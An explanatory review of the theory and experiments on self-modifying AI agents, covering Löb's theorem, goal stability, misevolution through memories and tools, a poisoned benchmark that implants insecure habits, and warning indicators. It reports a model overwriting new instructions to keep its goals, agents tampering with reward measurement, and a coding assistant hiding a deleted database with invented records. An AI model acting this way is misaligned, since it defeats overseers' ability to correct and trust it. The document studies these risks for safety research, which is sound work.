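*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The program starts with two parts. One deals with the outside world, using any method its builders choose. The other searches for a rewrite that it can prove meets this condition, using axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the program's own code and its utility function. When it finds one, the program makes the rewrite, which may replace the proof search itself.

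If the program leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof that making the current rewrite is better than leaving the code alone therefore already accounts for every alternative the program might have found later. Schmidhuber uses this to show that each rewrite is the best available, given the utility function and assuming that the axioms are consistent.

The program can also rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard. If it values correct payments, it could adopt a different function that would lead to more of them. It couldn't adopt an easier goal just because it is easier. But Schmidhuber notes that where endlessly repeating one simple action brings the most reward, the program may delete most of its software, including the proof search.

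Some of the necessary proofs are short. If an edit doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes almost no time to make, the program only has to prove that the edit saves more time than it takes, without calculating either amount. Most useful edits have no such short proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the program would miss some improvements even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, it would also miss those whose proofs it can't find in time.

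The axioms are probably a bigger obstacle in practice. Whether the invoice agent should stop checking suppliers after fifty clean invoices depends on how fraudsters would respond, and nobody has axioms that predict that. Schmidhuber allows axioms that state probabilities, but then the proof is only as reliable as those probabilities. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies this objection to proof-based agents in general, arguing that their starting probabilities are arbitrary, so their proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

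### Trusting a successor

Even with perfect axioms, a system that insists on proof has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does. The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, let $P$ be any statement, and let $\Box P$ mean "$T$ proves $P$". Then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } P$$

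In words, if $T$ can prove that its own proof of $P$ would be trustworthy, it can already prove $P$. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore establish that its own proof of a statement would be reliable only when it can already prove the statement.

Suppose agent A acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. A is considering building agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms but works much faster. A might reason as follows.

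1. B will act only if it has proved the action safe.
2. If B has proved an action safe, the action is safe.
3. So everything B does will be safe.

A can't establish step 2 in general. By Löb's theorem, A can establish step 2 for a particular action only if A can prove directly that the action is safe. A would therefore have to check B's actions one by one in advance, which would leave little point in building B. The same problem arises if B is the edited version of A.

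A could give B weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But B would then have to give its own successor still weaker axioms, so reasoning power would fall with every generation. Logicians have found ways to prevent this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes endless sequences of agents in which each can justify starting the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer follows.

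Another way to avoid the problem is to consider agents that reason in probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for such agents. They then sketch a proof that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it chooses its whole policy in advance and its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that plans everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, their simplest proof needs a further assumption, which they call "bold and unjustifiable", about how well the agent's choices fit together.

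Löb's theorem mainly shows that if a system required proof that each edit to itself was safe, it would refuse most edits. The system would stay largely unchanged, which is inconvenient but fairly safe. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to fear self-improvement, though it is sometimes cited as one. Today's self-editing agents edit themselves without such proof, so the theorem doesn't limit them.

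### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) sets proofs aside and examines what an agent would choose. At each step, the agent acts in the world and can also replace its policy or its utility function, with no penalty for the change itself. Whether it keeps its goal depends on how it values the future.

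Let $u_k$ be the utility function that the agent has at step $k$, and $h_k$ everything that has happened up to the end of that step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. At step $t$, the three kinds of agent value an action as

$$Q_{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

$$Q_{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

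$$Q_{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u_{t}(h_k)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's expectation if its current policy keeps choosing its actions, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ is its expectation if the edited policy chooses them. The hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but ignores how an edit would change its later actions. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts what its edited self will do.

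Suppose the invoice agent's utility function scores its work at an average of 0.8 a day, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The agent can keep this function or replace it with one that always returns 1. If it replaces the function, it no longer has a reason to check invoices, and from tomorrow its work scores only 0.1 a day by the original function. A steady score of $x$ a day is worth $x/(1-0.9) = 10x$ in total.

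| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of replacing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 | Replaces |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |
| Realistic | 8 | 1.7 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent counts 1 for each day after the replacement, starting today, for a discounted total of 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on working as before in either case. The realistic agent counts 0.8 for today and 0.1 for each later day, for a discounted total of $0.8 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.7$.

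Everitt and colleagues prove in general that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts also acts as well as possible by that function. At each step of the proof, a policy that would act worse has a lower value by the agent's current utility function, so the agent doesn't choose it. A realistic agent can still edit itself, for example to run faster, and its builders needn't penalise self-editing to keep it safe in this respect.

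*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a definite gain will not change its utility function. But this is also true of the ignorant agent, which expects no gain from doing so. If the ignorant agent instead chooses at random between options it values equally, it could lose its goal by accident, while the realistic agent would still keep its goal under the same rule.

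The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with how reward is measured. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a bug through which it can set its own utility to 1 forever. A realistic program leaves the bug alone, because using it would mean winning fewer games. But its utility function measures the reward that the chessboard software reports, so it could still tamper with that software. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents did something similar when they removed the markers for detecting fake tool use. Their goal was still a good score, but the edit interfered with how it was measured.

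A stable goal can also be the wrong one. If the designers want to correct a mistake in the original utility function, the realistic agent will resist. If it learns what people value by gradually changing its utility function, it will tend to edit itself so that it stops learning. Everitt and colleagues list both problems. A system that reliably keeps its goals is therefore reassuring about loss of control only if those goals were right to begin with or include accepting correction.

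### Small mistakes that grow

The realistic agent never makes a mistake in choosing, but every real system does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) instead considers an agent whose choices may fall short of the best possible one by a small amount $\varepsilon$, measured in total discounted utility.

They list ten assumptions, many of which come from the model of Everitt and colleagues. The agent can make any edit at any time, edits have no direct effect on the world, and each step is worth between 0 and 1. The agent runs forever and discounts the future at a constant rate. Nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues then ask how bad things could get, and find that the expected loss at step $t$ can reach

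$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is that the agent discounts future losses, so at the start, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. If the agent overlooks anything smaller than $\varepsilon$, it can overlook a loss of up to $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$ at step $t$, which grows exponentially with $t$.

If $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent can achieve at most 10, and an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is a thousandth of that. The worst possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, and the agent may be achieving nothing. Short-sighted agents can go wrong sooner, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error that is again a thousandth of the maximum, the worst possible loss takes nearly 700 steps to reach the maximum.

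Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that behaves almost this badly. It has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each version of the agent replaces itself with a slightly different one. With the numbers above, versions 1 to 66 take the useful action and all later versions take the useless one. Judged from step 1, taking the useless action from step 67 onwards loses less than 0.01 in discounted value, so the plan counts as nearly perfect. An agent that kept its original way of deciding would apply the same tolerance again at step 67 and reject the plan, because taking the useless action forever would then lose 10.

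The formula limits the loss to $1/(1-\gamma)$, but an agent that reaches this limit has nothing left to lose. Errors in an agent's utility function or beliefs don't compound in the same way. Suppose an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. If instead its beliefs about what happens next are off by up to 0.01, it can lose at most about 1.65. These losses don't grow because the agent judges every edit by the same slightly wrong standard and never accepts one that looks worse by it. In this model, careless decisions about edits are more dangerous in the long run than a slightly mistaken goal.

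These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do so badly. The assumption that nobody corrects the agent matters most for bounded self-editing. If staff restored the original agent every 20 steps, the worst loss under the formula would stay below 0.08, since $0.01/0.9^{19} \approx 0.074$. This assumes that the agent lets them restore it and that any damage it did in the meantime can be repaired.

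### Whether the system can still learn from correction

People can correct an agent by restoring an old version or by teaching it, but teaching works only if the agent can still learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that self-editing can destroy this ability while leaving present behaviour intact. They conclude that people should assess both what the system does now and what it will be able to learn after further edits.

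One argument starts from the fact that people correct AI systems largely through feedback, such as ratings or examples of better answers. Feedback works only if the system can represent what the feedback is about, gives it enough weight and accepts the resulting changes. An agent that can edit the parts of itself that do this may weaken them, and it has some incentive to, because corrections can lower the score it is trying to raise. Ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the change, because the agent would still do its familiar tasks well.

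For the invoice agent, the loss could take several forms. It might simplify its model of suppliers until it can no longer tell an honest mistake from fraud, so it treats corrections about fraud as noise. It might keep learning from its payment record but give staff corrections less weight each time it edits its learning rule. If each edit cuts that weight by 10%, about an eighth of it remains after twenty edits. Or it might adopt a rule for accepting edits under which it rejects any that would restore the weight.

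A system can also become so flexible that it stops generalizing from corrections. If staff correct twenty payments, the agent can store twenty exceptions and treat every other payment as before. Wang and colleagues link this to their earlier work in learning theory, in which they found that general guarantees of learning still hold under self-modification only if there is a limit on the capacity of the models an agent can turn itself into.

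Wang and colleagues' experiment is much weaker than their argument. They trained a simple classifier on artificial data and compared a copy that stopped optimising at a set limit with one that did 2.4 times as much optimisation. Both were about 92% accurate. The same small batch of corrections then improved accuracy on new correction examples by 0.50 percentage points in the first copy and 0.44 in the second. The stated uncertainty on each figure is several times larger than the difference between them. Neither copy modified itself, and the paper presents the study only as a toy illustration.

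They answer several objections. One is that hard limits on what a system can do are safer than relying on its willingness to learn. They agree that such limits are often the best immediate defence, but point out that a limit on actions doesn't keep the system open to new instructions when the rules change. Another is that a system that receives regular updates is correctable by definition. They reply that the updates can continue while having less and less effect. They concede a third objection, that keeping a system easy to teach may reduce its performance, but think the loss is acceptable where the stakes are high.

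In practice, they would give an agent a fixed batch of corrections after it edits itself and measure how far its behaviour shifts, including on cases the corrections didn't mention. An edit would have to pass two gates, one for performance and one for correctability, and the agent must not be able to rewrite either gate. This fits the result on realistic agents. An agent that protects a mistaken goal has a reason to make itself unteachable, and it might show no sign of this until somebody tries to correct it.

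The argument applies most directly to agents that change their weights or the way they learn. If the model is frozen and only its notes and instructions change, people can put it back into a clean scaffold, and it will respond to instructions as it did originally. An agent that is easy to teach is also at risk from intruders, who can teach it through the same channel as the staff.

### From idealised agents to language models

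A language model has no explicit utility function. What it pursues in a task depends on its weights and the text it receives. If an agent that processes invoices adds "pay small suppliers first" to its own instructions, it is hard to say whether the agent has changed its goal or only its way of reaching that goal.

One can always describe a model as if it had a utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns maximum utility whenever the agent follows the policy. But a function obtained this way only redescribes the model's behaviour, so we can't use it to predict which edits the model would make or refuse.

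The theory also defines self-modification differently. Everitt and colleagues don't count ordinary learning as a change of policy, as long as the learning rule stays the same, and Demski and colleagues treat an agent's memory as part of what it observes. By these definitions, the invoice agent doesn't modify itself when it saves a note, even if the note changes its behavior for months. Much of the self-editing that agents do today therefore falls outside the theorems.

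*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a deeper problem with standard theories of rational choice, in which the agent is outside its environment and larger than it. But an agent whose files are on the same computer as its work is part of its environment. Tětek and colleagues adopt the standard picture for convenience and admit that without it nobody has a clear definition of self-modification. According to a profile of Abram Demski by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his research would produce advice for work on language models if it goes well.

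The negative results apply to language models better than the positive ones do. If a nearly perfect agent can lose almost everything through its own edits, nobody should assume that a language model is safe from this because its current goals are good. The reassuring result about realistic agents requires an agent to foresee how it will behave after an edit and judge that behaviour by its present goal, and a language model can't be relied on to do both. A model that changes its instructions to finish its current task, without considering later tasks, is closer to the ignorant agent.

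People can test for these differences without finding an agent's utility function. They can ask the agent to predict how an edit will change its answers, then make the edit in a sandbox and compare the new answers with the prediction. They can also let the agent propose changes to its grading criteria and check whether those changes make the criteria easier to meet.

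## What experiments show about safety after self-editing

In theory, some agents that behave safely when installed would drift from that behavior after months of writing notes and tools for themselves. Since 2025, several research groups have tested real agents before and after self-editing, and most of the agents became less safe. In one experiment the agents became slightly safer, probably because of what they had been reading.

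### Four routes to misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for unintended harmful change in an agent's behaviour that results from its own accumulated memories, tools or edits. It can happen without anyone attacking the agent or deliberately training it on harmful examples. Shao and colleagues looked for misevolution in the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls through which the scaffold produces an answer).

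To study the effects of changing a model's weights, researchers tested models that had trained themselves on tasks of their own invention. Every model became less safe, even where the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated one kind of self-training and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Another model, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the share of tests in which this model completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%.

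Memory had a similar effect even though the model's weights stayed frozen. A coding agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench problems and saved the strategies it had learned. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious software. With those strategies in its memory, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it successfully carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent with ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent stayed safe for the first 50 rounds. Its safety had collapsed by round 60, after it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

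The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive, which gave it a reason to write a tool for the job. It then had to unpack another archive that might contain a trap. Across eight models, the second task in a pair ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, either because the tool was insecure or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

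In a test of workflow changes, a system spent 20 rounds rearranging its own model calls to score better on programming problems. The best arrangement generated three answers and combined them. The combining step could favour a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous, even though the arrangement looks harmless. The system's refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from an already low 36.3% to 5.6%.

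Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs, but none fully restored the original behaviour. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%. Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is shallow, that agents rely too much on their own past, and that repeated practice strengthens the habit of finishing the task. They recommend something close to bounded self-editing, but with a safety test for each changed part before it goes into use.

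### Forty cases with a misleading memory

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) repeated the memory and tool experiments with newer models. The report comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory and shares several authors with the 2025 study, so it is more an update than an independent check.

The memory test had 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a list of past actions with the feedback on each, followed by a new request. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the response was safe. An unsafe response could be as minor as offering a refund that the customer didn't ask for. The 2025 version of the test also included a medical agent that offered reassurance and deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

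One of the eleven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe responses with or without the memories. The table shows the average share of unsafe responses for the other ten.

| Domain | Without memories | With memories | With memories and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 53% | 89% | 59% |
| Customer service | 1% | 98% | 88% |
| Medicine | 0% | 70% | 61% |
| Finance | 1% | 35% | 26% |

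With memory, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe behavior rose from 0% to 100% in customer service and from 0% to 50% in medicine, but stayed at 0% in finance. The sales results are weaker evidence of memory's effect, because the ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of sales cases without it.

The reminder, an added safety instruction, returned the sales result almost to its starting level and had little effect in the other domains. Its effect on individual models was inconsistent. GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. Two models got worse in sales by 20 points, a difference of only two cases each, since each domain had about ten.

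These effects are large, but the researchers designed the cases to mislead. The results show what a model does when its record contains a bad shortcut that earned good ratings, not how often ordinary work produces such a record. An invoice agent's real notes would probably contain a few bad lessons among hundreds of routine ones. The simulated agent that discovered refunds is better evidence of what ordinary work produces, since it built up its own record, but it was a single agent.

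### Tools that agents reuse

Liu and colleagues also repeated the 25 pairs of tool tasks. Agents reused their own tools with unsafe results in 24% (GPT-5.2) to 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was no exception this time, at 40%.

Every model scores 0% before self-editing by definition, because a failure counts only when the agent reuses a tool it has stored. This makes the increase look dramatic, though a model writing the same code afresh might have made the same mistake. The experiment therefore shows that agents often carry insecure tools into sensitive work, but not how much safer they would be without a tool library.

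Reminders to treat self-made tools as potentially unsafe helped a little. Among the ten models with published results, the average rate fell from 43% to 35%. Half of that improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro, whose rate fell from 56% to 16%. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ByteDance's Doubao didn't change, and Kimi K2's rose from 40% to 52%.

The reminders worked better on a related problem, malicious code hidden in projects that agents download from the internet. Without a reminder, the models accepted 82% to 95% of these projects. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro accepted about 3%, while three other models still accepted more than 80%. Developers therefore can't assume that a reminder that works on one model will work on another.

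### Two days on a forum for agents

The same report contains the main evidence for the opposite conclusion. OpenClaw is a free program that turns a language model into a personal agent and keeps the agent's core instructions in a file called SOUL. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post and comment, while able to edit their own SOUL files. Some models made far more edits than others, and agents that began with strict security instructions mostly left them unchanged.

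The researchers then tested resistance to prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. They prepared 30 web pages containing such instructions. Four models read the pages, first with an original SOUL file and then with one that an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 had edited during its time on the forum.

| Model | Attacks that worked, original file | Attacks that worked, self-edited file |
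|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The improvement ranges from 3 to 20 percentage points. One case accounts for 3.3 points, so two of the four models improved by a single case.

A more important limitation is that all four models used the same edited file. Only MiniMax-M2.1 used a file that its own agent had edited, and it had only one failure to eliminate. The other three results show that a model can benefit from security advice that a different model wrote, but they aren't evidence about what happens when those three models edit themselves.

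The forum also had an unusual amount of content about safety. Of its 100 most popular posts, 34 were about safety awareness, and about a quarter of the posts in random samples discussed either safety or attacks. Liu and colleagues attribute this to heavy human interference in the forum's content. An agent that spends two days reading warnings about scams may well write some of them down, but it might write down different lessons from a forum about closing sales quickly.

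The test also covered only one of the six forms in which the agents stored what they learned. The researchers tested the SOUL file and left out the others, which included notes, logs, skills and changes to Python code, because they were hard to reproduce. Thirty cases of one kind of attack can't support Liu and colleagues' broad conclusion that self-modification on the forum preserves safety. But the experiment does count against the claim that self-editing always makes an agent less safe.

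*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a later study of thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, used a more cautious setup in which no agent could write to its own SOUL file. This was an attempt to prevent the agents' personalities from drifting.

### A poisoned benchmark

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studied what happens when someone tries to corrupt the self-editing process, which nobody was trying to do in the experiments above. The title refers to a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson about compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form that computers can run. Thompson described a compiler that secretly put a flaw into each new version of itself, even when programmers built the new version from clean source code. Roesner and Kohno asked whether self-modifying coding agents could pass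 on a flaw in a similar way.

Researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents a poisoned set of tests that rewarded an insecure programming practice. In the successful runs, the agents wrote the practice into their own tools or instructions, then followed it in nearly every attempt at ordinary tasks that didn't call for it. Agents that improved themselves on a clean version of the tests wrote safe code every time.

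Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated agent from each system, removed the poisoned tests and let the agents keep editing themselves. The table shows how many of 30 answers to ordinary tasks were still insecure after several more generations.

| System | Clean tests | General security tests | Tests matched to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | 28 | 27 | 8 |
| SICA | 30 | 30 | 0 |
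| Hyperagents | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The harm persisted through later edits unless those edits responded to tests that penalised it. The insecure code still worked, so clean tests gave the agents no reason to change it. Even with tests that penalised the flaw, two of the systems kept traces of it, and only Hyperagents deleted it completely. Such tests are also limited because somebody has to know what the flaw is before they can write them.

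The attack was unreliable, and several other flaws that Roesner and Kohno tried didn't take hold. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, they first had to rewrite an internal prompt, because the original instructed agents to make general improvements rather than ones tailored to particular tests. The system's designers had included that instruction to keep the agents from specialising too much, and it seems to have made the system safer by accident. The attack failed against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the modified Darwin Gödel Machine but worked against it in the other two systems, so a model's resistance also depends on the scaffold around it.

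Automated review didn't stop the attack either. SICA's committee of three language-model reviewers approved the harmful edits. In one run, the agent pointed out the security problem and proposed a fix, but the reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the harmful instruction stayed in. When the researchers added a fourth reviewer to look for security problems, it accepted the first harmful proposal, reasoning that the agent would otherwise fail its tests, but rejected the next one. A reviewer that considers test scores has some of the same incentive to accept harmful edits as the agent it reviews.

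A person who read these edits would probably have caught the flaw, since it was familiar and the instructions were in plain language. In that sense, the results support keeping edits readable and having people review them.

### What decides the direction of drift

An agent that keeps whatever scores well will drift towards what its scores reward. The refund agent learned from customers' ratings, and the contaminated coding agents learned from poisoned tests. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that started out well aligned, whose good behaviour eroded quickly once breaking the rules repeatedly brought higher rewards. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, traces this drift to the step where a system chooses which edits to keep, though it doesn't assume that safety and usefulness always conflict.

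An agent can also become less safe by doing harmless work well, so rewards for bad behaviour aren't the whole explanation. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up memories from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful requests. All seven became less safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect score in the Shanghai memory cases, but with these memories it carried out 23% of the harmful requests in one web test, up from 17% without them. In the household test, its rate rose from 30.1% to 39.0%.

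The content of the memories, rather than their length, caused the decline in safety. To test whether any long addition to a prompt would distract a model from its safety training, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o had gone from 37% to 51% on the web test with the memories, but only to 38% with the substitute text. The memories described how to get things done and contained nothing about when to refuse. Adding memories of refusals slowed the decline, but the agents then began to refuse harmless requests as well.

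*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to show the opposite about harmless experience. The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills. Each combination worked through 18 tasks, half of them harmful, and then did three harmless tasks in a new session, carrying over only its saved skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. On average, harm occurred in 13.1% of the final tasks. When the researchers replaced the harmful tasks with harmless ones, the figure fell to 1.5%.

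Zhao and colleagues tested whether an agent would obey a harmful request, while Mao and colleagues tested whether it would do harm when the request was innocent. Together, the studies suggest that harmless experience makes agents more likely to obey harmful requests but doesn't teach them harmful habits, which they mostly learn from harmful tasks. Only a few such tasks are needed. In two combinations the researchers examined more closely, the first three harmful tasks raised the rate of later harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%.

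It is harder to say how much drift to expect in practice. In *SEABench* (2026), self-editing agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts (32%), while unedited agents had 833 in the same number of attempts (24%). The researchers found these cases by looking for failures, so both rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The unedited agents still failed three-quarters as often as the self-editing ones, so much of the danger was present before the models edited anything.

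People can also change the direction of the effect on safety by controlling what an agent keeps. In tests of nine models, *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that safety instructions gave limited protection against bad memories and that actively correcting the memories worked better. Mao and colleagues checked each skill twice, once when the agent wrote it and again when the agent retrieved it for a later task. In the two combinations where they tried this, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version, which put a repaired skill into use only if it still did its job, reduced harm to 5.3% and kept completion at 52.0%.

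Such checks needn't be constant. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study in which a separate language model supervised self-training, found that low to moderate supervision gave nearly all the benefit. This is encouraging for companies that can't review every edit, though Roesner and Kohno's reviewers are a reminder that a supervising model can be persuaded to allow things it shouldn't. Nobody has yet shown that a self-editing loop can stay safe without human input.

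The company's most important choice may therefore be how it rates the invoice agent's work. If staff praise the agent for paying quickly, it will probably save notes about which checks it can skip. If they also credit it for catching false invoices, and remove bad notes when they find them, the same ability to edit itself could make it more careful.

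## How much an observed self-edit reveals about a system

Self-editing made most of the agents in these experiments less safe and a few slightly safer, so knowing only that an agent has edited itself doesn't show whether it became less safe. If staff find that an invoice agent rewrote its instructions overnight, they have to decide whether to switch it off at once or leave it running until they can review the change. Military analysts face a similar problem when they see tanks near a border, which could be there for an invasion or an exercise.

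### Indicators and indications

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts listed what an adversary would probably do before attacking, such as deploying forces or building up equipment, and then watched for those things. Each item on such a list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. For example, "Field hospitals move towards the border" is an indicator, and a satellite photograph of the tents is an indication. Writing the list first helps because analysts then can't decide afterwards that whatever they happened to see was ominous.

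Tkeshelashvili and colleagues applied this method to AI in February 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). They use "indicators" for behaviours that could, in theory, signal progress towards loss of control, and "indications" for documented cases from a laboratory or ordinary use. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training), and model and behaviour drift.

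Self-editing isn't on the list. Recursive self-improvement appears under drift, as a future scenario in which systems change their own architecture or training without human involvement. Its signs would be unlogged changes to the model, retraining, and unexpected parameter shifts. IST would therefore have people look for changes missing from the log, so a logged note about Swiss francs would not raise an alarm.

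An unlogged change is a useful warning sign only where record-keeping is good. At a company where engineers forget to log half of their changes, one more unlogged change means very little. Checking for unlogged changes can also miss a self-editing loop that is openly logged. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, recorded every one of its self-edits in an archive.

One of the documented cases involves a self-edit, though IST classifies it as scheming and self-preservation. In an experiment by Meinke and colleagues (2024), Claude 3 Opus received new instructions, overwrote them to keep its existing goals, and added a note telling its future self never to allow a change. The content of the edit was alarming, and would have been just as alarming in a complete log. But the researchers had set up the conflict, and they acknowledged that the model might have been matching a familiar pattern instead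 of reasoning strategically.

IST also proposes a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Name | What people have observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No indications in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | High | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
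| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and there is harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they describe an incident that is enough for level 2 under their table. In 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database and then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the loss. They also warn that by level 4 the systems involved may already be in use everywhere.

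The levels reflect where signs have appeared and how often they occur together, but not how often harmless systems show the same signs. Without that information, nobody can tell how strongly a sign indicates loss of control.

### The arithmetic of a warning sign

Let $D$ mean that a system is dangerous and $E$ that someone has observed a particular sign. In its odds form, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}$$

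The left side is the odds of danger after seeing the sign, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before seeing it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often dangerous systems show the sign divided by how often harmless ones do. If the ratio is 1, the sign gives no information about whether a system is dangerous.

Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 5 are dangerous, so the odds that any one of them is dangerous are 5 to 995. All 5 dangerous agents edit themselves, and so do 900 of the others. The likelihood ratio is

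$$\frac{5/5}{900/995} \approx 1.1$$

and the odds become 5 to 900. That is a probability of 5/905, or about 0.6%, compared with 0.5% before anyone saw an edit.

A narrower sign is an edit that nobody approved and that doesn't appear in the log. Three of the 5 dangerous agents make such edits, and so do 10 of the other 995. The likelihood ratio is about 60, which raises the odds of danger to 3 to 10 and the probability to 3/13, or 23%. The agent is still probably harmless, perhaps with a broken logging program, but few companies would leave it running while they investigated.

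The narrower sign misses two of the dangerous agents, which are among the 987 that have made no unapproved, unlogged edits. About 0.2% of the agents without such edits are therefore dangerous, so the absence of these edits is mildly reassuring but doesn't prove that an agent is safe.

A second unlogged edit may add no evidence of danger, because the same fault may have kept both edits out of the log. If the logging program failed on Tuesday, every edit since then is missing, and staff learn no more from the tenth missing entry than from the first. By contrast, if the two edits were independent evidence, the odds would rise another sixtyfold and the probability of danger would reach about 95%. Staff would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as what the edits changed.

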